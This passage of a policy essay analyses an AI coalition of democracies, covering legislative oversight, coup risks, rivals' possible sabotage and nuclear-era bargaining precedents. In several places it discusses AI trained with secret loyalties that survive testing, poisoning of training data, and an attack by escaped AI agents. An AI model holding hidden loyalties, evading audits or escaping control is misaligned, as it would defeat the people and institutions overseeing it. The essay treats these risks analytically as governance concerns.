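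Congress had more power, because the submarines belong to the US Navy. Under the US Code, the president may transfer up to two submarines from the existing fleet, but only after certifying to Congress that the transfer won't weaken America's own undersea forces. Congress also requires the president to send it the text of any non-binding AUKUS document, including side letters, within 30 days, so officials cannot hide a promise from Congress by making it non-binding. The same law requires a report every two years that covers cooperation on AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XIII, Subtitle B* (2023).

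The public learned much less from the executive's own review. The Pentagon finished it in December 2025 and disclosed few details. The Congressional Research Service quotes a press report that officials had to rewrite the review to match Trump's enthusiasm for the pact.

In Australia, dissatisfied citizens funded their own inquiry, led by former minister Peter Garrett. In November 2026 it recommended abandoning the submarines as soon as possible, according to Times Higher Education's *Nuclear submarine pact ‘distorting’ Australian HE towards defence*. On its website, the inquiry claims that the deal had "zero" parliamentary scrutiny (AUKUS Public Inquiry, 2026). That overlooks the treaties committee, but independent MPs had asked unsuccessfully for a parliamentary inquiry into the whole pact. Parker (2026), in *Australia needs serious discussion on AUKUS. This inquiry didn’t deliver it*,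 finds some of the recommendations sensible and others tangential or concerning.

Congress could stop the submarines, while the Australian and British parliaments could do little more than advise, delay or refuse money. An AI coalition would probably repeat this pattern, since most of what members want to share is American. Australia has years to reconsider before its first submarine arrives, but an AI training run might finish before an allied committee held its first hearing.

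### Coups by AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though they have been rare in stable democracies. Advanced AI would weaken one obstacle to coups, the need for people willing to follow orders, because its developers could train it to obey one person. They could also give it a secret loyalty that survives testing and that it passes on when it helps build the next model. Even without such loyalties, a few officials with exclusive access to the best AI would have an enormous advantage in hacking, propaganda and political strategy.

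In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help his party win landslide elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature.

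A coalition project could be the start of this scenario, since it would concentrate AI development, keep it secret and justify both by pointing to China. Forethought recommends against centralising development unless other risks require it. If several projects are similarly advanced, each can check the others' models for hidden loyalties, but auditors of a single project far ahead of the rest might have to rely on that project's own AI.

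But a coalition could also make a coup harder. Forethought wants legislatures, courts and ideally allies to oversee any centralised project. Foreign auditors don't depend on the president for their jobs, so they may report things that his officials would not. But they would need access to the models the government uses, including military ones.

Democracy might also decline without a coup. Governments that live on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Forethought suggests that the same could happen to a government that lives on taxes from AI companies. A coalition that enriched its members would increase this risk, and would also make it more expensive to expel a member whose democracy was declining.

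### Who would hold the leading member to the rules?

Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. His wider civil-liberties conditions for coalition members have no one to enforce them.

Other alliances of democracies have been poor at disciplining members. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expulsion. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. It began this process against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018 but never suspended either country's voting rights, partly because the two governments protected each other. Withholding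 money worked better, and in 2023 Hungary changed some of its laws on the courts to release billions of euros in frozen funds.

An AI coalition could similarly withhold chips or model access from any member except the United States, where most of the enforcement would have to come from Congress, the courts and voters. Allies could therefore ask Congress to pass the civil-liberties safeguards before they join. A later Congress could repeal these laws, but it would have to do so in public.

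*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an opinion piece in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, objects to the whole test. It argues that a government's treatment of its own people says little about its threat to others, and that the United States has been far more aggressive abroad than China. Many readers will reject that comparison, but the general point is fair, since democracies can also use force abroad. A coalition could add limits on attacking other countries to its conditions. It would still need to protect elections and civil liberties at home, because voters and courts may be the only ones able to stop a leader who breaks those limits.

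### What the public wants

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, helped to run the survey.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, got a similar result that autumn. In its survey of 2,000 Americans, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. The two surveys' sponsors have nearly opposite aims, so their similar results are better evidence than either survey alone.

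Opinion outside the United States is a problem for an American-led coalition. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

These surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and the American block on Anthropic's models. In June 2026, Amodei described "a remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI", so support for caution may have grown since. But people who want caution might not accept losing a race, and Gallup did not ask whether they would accept a Chinese lead in return for safety rules. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to choose between racing China, slowing down alone and slowing down together under inspection, with the likely downsides of each stated.

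### Usable remedies

#### Committees with security clearance

Some legislators can examine secret work on behalf of the rest. In March 2026, Australia created a defence committee that can receive classified information. The Parliamentary Library's *Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025* describes a committee of up to 13 members, with a government majority and a government chair. Ministers can issue certificates to stop people from giving evidence. The Senate had rejected an almost identical bill in 2024 because the parties disagreed about who should sit on the committee.

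The law reserves no seats for smaller parties or independents, although one MP pointed out that more than 30 per cent of voters supported them. In *Speaking on the importance for transparency on AUKUS*, Scamps warns of a small group of insiders who see only selected information and avoid public debate. The Lowy Institute thinks the aim is "co-option rather than openness".

A coalition could require each member country's committee to include several political parties, and allow the committee to announce that it opposes a decision without revealing the secret reasons. The agreement would also have to authorise these committees to read shared secrets, because allies usually forbid one another to pass them on without permission. Otherwise, a Dutch committee might be unable to see an American test report.

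#### Expiry dates

Britain has long used expiry dates to control its army. The Armed Forces Act lapses unless Parliament renews it every year, and Parliament must replace it with a new act every five years. Parliament adopted a similar rule after the revolution of 1688, when it feared that a king might turn the army on his subjects. A joint AI project could require a vote in each member's parliament every two years, whereas the Geelong Treaty lasts fifty years.

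China might wait for the deadline, or one distracted parliament might end the coalition by accident. Members could reduce these risks by letting only the authority to train new models expire, while chip controls, inspections and protection for existing weights continued.

#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen citizens to hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, and voters approved a change to the constitution in 2018. Several coalition countries could hold assemblies on the same questions about the project, such as whether the police may use its models. The assemblies could not examine classified test results, so committees with security clearance would still be needed.

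#### Published principles for secret work

Governments can keep operations secret while publishing the rules that govern them, as the Pentagon does with its directive on autonomous weapons. A coalition could publish who may use its models, which uses it forbids and how the models should respond to an unlawful order. Forethought proposes publishing redacted versions of the most sensitive instructions and showing the full versions to several overseers, including legislators from all major parties. Voters would then know what their representatives were checking, and an engineer who saw a violation could cite a written rule when reporting it.

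### Does consent take too long?

Amodei complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. Speed mattered less for AUKUS, whose submarines will take decades to build. An AI coalition with a lead of four to nine months could lose between a third and three-quarters of it if all work stopped for a three-month parliamentary review.

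But most of the work can continue. Parliament can examine a draft during negotiations, and laboratories can keep testing existing models. Only irreversible steps, such as handing over weights, have to wait for approval. In an emergency, ministers could halt a training run immediately and ask parliament to confirm the halt within 30 days.

Skipping consent can also lose time later. Suppose it saves three months now but makes a future government more likely to cancel the programme, which would delay the work by 12 months. Skipping consent then saves time on average only if it raises the chance of cancellation by less than 25 percentage points (3 ÷ 12). A review can lower that chance by winning over the opposition before it takes office.

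A parliament may also refuse consent. If the Dutch parliament does, the coalition could lose a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. If members learn of an objection before they share model weights, they can still change the terms or choose a looser arrangement.

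## Managing how rivals respond

If the Chinese government dislikes the coalition, it can withhold minerals, steal models, build a bloc of its own or attack data centres. Its choice will depend partly on what it thinks the coalition is for.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, so everyone can end up in more danger even if nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

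AI has both features, at least in cyber conflict. An American engineer who uses a model to find and repair flaws in power-station software could use the same model to find flaws in Chinese power stations. Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

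Most of the coalition's measures look different to Beijing than to the members. Members withhold chips to gain time for safety work, but the same controls would help keep China weak forever. Some advocates have said things that could suggest this is the goal. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying the Soviet collapse of that year as a disaster to avoid.

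American officials have tried to reassure China. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In the same discussion he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. Colby considers these positions compatible, though a balance that favours the United States presumably does not favour China.

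### China's position and its institutions

China objected to AI coalitions well before Pax Silica. In October 2023 Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In February 2026 China's foreign ministry criticised the rules of "small circles" in response to an American alliance on critical minerals (People's Daily, *China slams "small circles" rules disrupting int'l economic, trade order*, 2026). Five months later, a ministry spokesman opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and technological blockades (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). The ministry did not name Pax Silica in either statement. The complaint about ideology fits Amodei's coalition of democracies better than it fits Pax Silica, which admits monarchies.

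China published its alternative, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in July 2025. Like the Pax Silica Declaration, the plan is non-binding. In it, China gives the United Nations the central role and asks governments to share open models, help poorer countries build computing infrastructure and develop common ways of assessing risk.

That same month, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, according to the news site Arab48. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,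 telling the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

As of early December, the organisation seemed to exist mostly on paper. It could become the centre of a rival bloc by offering poorer countries cheap models and a say in the rules. It cannot replace the chips the coalition withholds, because none of its reported founders controls a chokepoint. The blocs also still overlap, since Kazakhstan belongs to this one and, according to The National, to Pax Silica.

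### Responses short of an attack

#### A faster programme at home

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a coalition that announces a race could start one. Beijing kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is some evidence for their view, because a government that wanted the most powerful AI as soon as possible would probably have let more of them in. But the Chinese government may also believe that it can win a long race only with its own chips.

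#### Theft

Theft becomes more attractive as chips become harder to buy. The coalition can respond with tighter security, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that close surveillance may drive away talented researchers, and that gathering all the work in one guarded place makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

#### Rare-earth controls

China's clearest success so far came from its control of rare earths. In October 2025, a month after the United States restricted exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended their measures under a truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* instead describes China's controls as a response to American tariffs. Whichever mainly prompted them, the controls got Washington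 to suspend its export rule within weeks.

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. China's separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line for China".

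China cannot rely on mineral embargoes indefinitely, since each one encourages other countries to open their own mines and refineries. But those take years to build, so a coalition that intends to tighten its controls should stockpile minerals first. An early sign of retaliation would be Chinese officials taking longer to approve mineral exports.

### The Manhattan Trap

Sabotage and war would be much more serious responses. Corin Katzke, of Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, argue that a race to superintelligence would make them likely. They start from two beliefs held by those who favour racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They do not try to prove either belief, but argue that anyone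 who holds both should oppose a race.

If China expected an American project to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have good reason to strike before the project finished. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope that America would not answer a limited attack with an all-out one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging states regularly entered direct military conflict.

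Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, China keeps up and America gets no decisive advantage. If they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which America might escape:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean, in which case America has no rival to race against.
- America hides the project, though its size, power use and chip orders would probably give it away.
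- China thinks it can still win, which requires a race so close that America has no time to spare for safety.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. A sudden leap also leaves researchers the least time to work out how to control the AI. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow their own government.

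#### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which must be a slip, since holding back would then always be better.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 1 + *t*. Holding back is better once *t* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so inspections would not need to be close to perfect.

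That low threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assume that the loser of a race is at the winner's mercy, so 0 may be too high a payoff for a state that holds back while its rival races. If the payoff is −20, the state has to be more than 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too (21 ÷ 29). Inspections could still provide that much confidence, but they would have to be much better than the lower threshold requires.

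#### Replies

A defender of the coalition can reject the first belief, because a coalition that wants a lead of several months for safety work and bargaining need not expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. But a defender who rejects that belief can no longer justify haste by saying that coming second means subjugation.

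The second belief is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which makes a preventive war less likely. China might therefore understand the danger only when it was too late to stop the American project. Escaping the trap this way would be risky, because China would be most tempted to attack if it saw America's AI suddenly start improving itself very quickly.

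Fear of nuclear retaliation would also restrain an attacker. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing project, but they add that America risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, even if neither side bombed a data centre.

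### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same fear but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that no major power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so each can expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

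A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then bribe employees to tamper with the model's weights, or corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, its hackers could openly attack the data centre's cooling or electricity supply. It would next strike the data centre with missiles, and then threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. But they do not expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, place data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors who can tell a bid for superintelligence from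 an ordinary online service. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither superpower could hope to escape retaliation.

The standoff is meant to be temporary. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections, and eventually shared off-switches, to reduce the risk of sabotage. The standoff would also limit how large a lead is worth having for a coalition, since a rival that thought it was about to fall permanently behind would attack.

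#### What could go wrong

Past sabotage of dangerous projects is weak evidence of what China and America would dare to do to each other. Barnett and Scher list the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and the later cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea, but none of these targets had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with. Sabotage also delayed Iran and North Korea without making them give up their programmes.

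Deterrence requires each side to know what will provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but governments could easily disagree about which AI training runs had become threatening. A government that attacks early may hit an ordinary business, but if it waits too long, the attack will be useless.

Secret sabotage is also a poor threat if the victim never notices it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the unpredictability of training as cover for saboteurs, because nobody can be sure why a model turned out badly. A developer might therefore fail to notice real sabotage, or blame China for a bug in its own software. An attack by escaped AI agents, like the one on Hugging Face in July, might look like a government operation.

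The standoff might also become more dangerous as AI improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI-assisted monitoring could make covert sabotage impossible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten each other only with missiles. Barnett and Scher add that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and a coalition that became very good at protecting its secrets would leave China unable to do either.

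### When a rival would attack

Suppose a rival loses 100 if the coalition dominates it and nothing if the coalition treats it fairly. The rival also loses 20 if it attempts sabotage, which stops the coalition's project half the time. If *f* is the chance of fair treatment, the rival's expected loss is 100(1 − *f*) if it waits and 20 + 50(1 − *f*) if it attempts sabotage, because it still faces the coalition whenever sabotage fails. It therefore attempts sabotage if *f* is below 60 per cent.

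The threshold changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | The rival attacks if | It needs to put fair treatment at |
|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 20 < 50(1 − *f*) | 60% |
| Retaliation doubles the cost of sabotage | 40 < 50(1 − *f*) | 20% |
| Better defences halve the chance of success | 20 < 25(1 − *f*) | 20% |
| The coalition always dominates a rival whose sabotage fails | 20 + 50 < 100(1 − *f*) | 30% |
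| The project also has a 10% chance of a disaster that costs the rival 100 | 20 < 50(1 − 0.9*f*) | 67% |

A rival that sees the coalition building strong defences may attack before they are finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose fortification for this reason, although the third row seems to favour it. The last row shows that fairness is not enough if the rival thinks the coalition may lose control of its AI. A rival that put the chance of this above 40 per cent would attack even if it completely trusted the coalition's intentions. Convincing evidence of safety is therefore also a way to avoid sabotage.

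#### Assurances that a rival could believe

An assurance is convincing only if a coalition that wanted to dominate would be unlikely to give it. Suppose the rival initially thinks the coalition is equally likely to be fair or domineering. The percentages in the middle columns below are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the last column.

| What the rival sees | Chance if the coalition is fair | Chance if it is domineering | Belief in fair treatment afterwards |
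|---|---|---|---|
| An official denies hostile aims | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The coalition admits inspectors to its largest training runs | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The coalition tightens chip controls | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Spies discover a hidden training run | 10% | 40% | 20% |

A speech like Colby's does little to reassure a rival, because a coalition would make it whether or not it had something to hide. In this example, the speech leaves the rival's trust below the 60 per cent it needs in the basic case. Inspections work much better, since a coalition with something to hide would avoid them. Other useful assurances include announcing large training runs in advance and accepting legal limits on using AI to track China's nuclear submarines or disable its warning satellites. Talking about permanent dominance or breaking an earlier promise would lower the rival's trust.

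Inspections are risky for the coalition too. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is less of a problem for superintelligence, because it would need the very largest data centres, which states could keep separate from military computing. They acknowledge that monitoring would get harder if developers learned to train such systems on scattered machines or with far fewer chips.

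### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

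Trump undercut the reassurance the same day. According to CBS News, he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that its lead was at least a year, and he promised to "keep it that way". Most measurements suggest a shorter lead. Exaggerating it may please voters, but it also gives Beijing more reason to fear falling permanently behind.

In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would let the two governments warn each other promptly about serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report that quotes him directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks had not yet taken place, and that neither government had said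 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis looking for the right person to call.

#### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. By China's account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

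The most specific result of the talks is poorly documented. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as later telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer promise is broader, but neither side has a text to hold the other to.

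Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Those talks could be a place to seek limits on using AI against nuclear forces, although the declaration does not appear to have mentioned AI.

The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. That week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on rented chips. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the Nvidia smuggling scandal had probably also made AI safety talks less likely, because Beijing sees American officials fighting one another and does not know whom to talk to.

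Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trump will find it harder to deliver what he promises there. William Yang, of the International Crisis Group, expects more tit-for-tat measures once the new Congress convenes in January, including renewed Chinese restrictions on rare earths. The trade truce also expires that month.

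## Offering outsiders terms for a lasting settlement

The coalition needs a settlement with the states outside it, above all China, even if its rivals decide not to attack. It has to offer terms that outsiders prefer to racing, and they have to believe it will honour those terms once it is much stronger.

### What each side would give

The coalition would mainly demand that nobody train or run frontier AI unless others can inspect and stop it. Outsiders would declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and prevent secret projects on their territory. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up only the option of having one later. China, however, would give up control over a programme that its leaders may consider essential to their survival.

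The coalition could offer several things in return, and some are much easier to take back than others.

| Offer | What the outsider gains | Can the coalition take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on the coalition's servers | Help with research, industry and cyberdefence | Yes, at once |
| Medicines developed with AI | Better health, and drug factories if the coalition shares the designs | It can stop supplies, but not recall designs |
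| Money | Help with lost jobs or new power stations | It can stop only future payments |
| Chips | Computing power on the outsider's own soil | No, though it can withhold repairs and software updates |
| A promise not to attack | Less need to arm | Yes, by breaking it |

If the coalition can withdraw a benefit, it can punish an outsider for cheating. But the outsider could lose the benefit in an unrelated quarrel, as America's allies learned when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A settlement probably needs some benefits that the coalition can withdraw and some that it cannot.

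Medicines and model access might satisfy a small country, but China would also want the coalition to give up some power. The coalition would have to open its largest training runs to foreign inspectors and accept limits on military AI. It would also have to avoid gaining a lead so large that it could ignore the agreement.

Paying states to give up frontier programmes could encourage others to start programmes so they can be paid to stop. The coalition can reduce this incentive by offering the same basic benefits to every state that accepts the rules, whether or not it has a programme.

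### Three nuclear offers

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the penalties for violations were in place.

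Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their UN veto to protect violators. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because America could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

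Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Soviet Union would keep its veto, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Each side found the other's plan unacceptable.

In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

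The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a fairer order of steps. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to bargain it away. Stalin did approve a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but the Wilson Center cautions that he may not have wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

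The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs during the talks on the Baruch Plan. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. An AI coalition would repeat Baruch's mistake if it asked China to open its data centres first and promised to open its own only once the coalition was satisfied.

#### Atoms for Peace

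By December 1953 the Soviet Union had the bomb too, so President Eisenhower could no longer offer to give up a monopoly. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology through an international agency, which began work in 1957 as the IAEA. The United States also supplied many countries directly with research reactors, fuel and training. In return, these countries promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes, and many accepted inspections. O'Keefe credits the speech with laying the foundation for the nuclear laws and institutions that followed.

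This trade also spread knowledge that governments could use to make weapons. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully. In 1974 it used plutonium from the reactor to set off a nuclear explosion that it called peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the plutonium and its trained scientists.

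A coalition could avoid some of this by letting outsiders use its models without giving them the weights or training methods. Chips would be harder to share safely. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so tight restrictions on them would also deny outsiders many of the benefits they had been promised.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

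Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Five states may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined, but the exceptions include India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

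In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but American security guarantees also persuaded countries such as West Germany and Japan not to build nuclear weapons.

The treaty set no deadline for disarmament. The nine nuclear states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

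In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Negotiators had already weakened their draft by removing its call for talks on a successor to New START. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Disarmament campaigners blame the nuclear-armed states more broadly.

If only coalition members could build frontier AI, the arrangement would be similarly unequal. The NPT survived its inequality partly because most governments did not want nuclear weapons very badly. More of them may want frontier AI, which could help them run their economies as well as defend themselves. They have also seen the nuclear powers keep their weapons for more than fifty years after promising, with no deadline, to work toward disarmament.

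### The commitment problem

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads left on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in writing to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. But it could not get them back when Russia broke its promise.

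In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains why such promises are hard to make believable. Two governments that understand each other perfectly and both prefer a deal to war can still fail to reach one if either would later gain by breaking it and nobody could enforce it. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A reputation for fair dealing does not solve this, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate.

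A coalition whose power is growing has a similar problem. Suppose it and a rival divide 100 units a year for ten years. If the rival fought now, it could expect 40 a year but would lose 100 once, for a total of 300. If it waits a year, the coalition becomes so strong that it has to concede only 5 a year. Even if the coalition gave the rival everything in the first year, the rival would get only 145 in total (100 + 9 × 5), so it fights.

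Both would do better with a deal that gave the rival 35 a year. The rival would get 350 instead of 300, and the coalition would get 650, compared with 600 minus its own war costs. But the coalition has no reason to keep giving the rival 35 after the first year. The deal works only if something guarantees the rival about 30 a year from then on.

Some concessions also make the weaker side still weaker in the next negotiation. Powell (2006) gives the example of the Munich crisis of 1938, when the fate of Czechoslovakia affected the future balance of power. If China stopped its largest training runs and revealed where its chips were, it would have less to bargain with the following year.

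#### Agreeing before the result is known

Two rival governments can make a deal more easily while each thinks it might lose the AI race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that America and China could promise now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever wins. A government should value a guaranteed 20 per cent of future resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything, because the first fifth matters far more to it than the last. But the winner would have no reason left to share, so the promise needs something to enforce it.

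*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt an American promise not to threaten other states' survival. Penalties for breaking the promise that seem large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Even if today's leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or lose an election. Public promises are especially weak, because American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China and gained from it.

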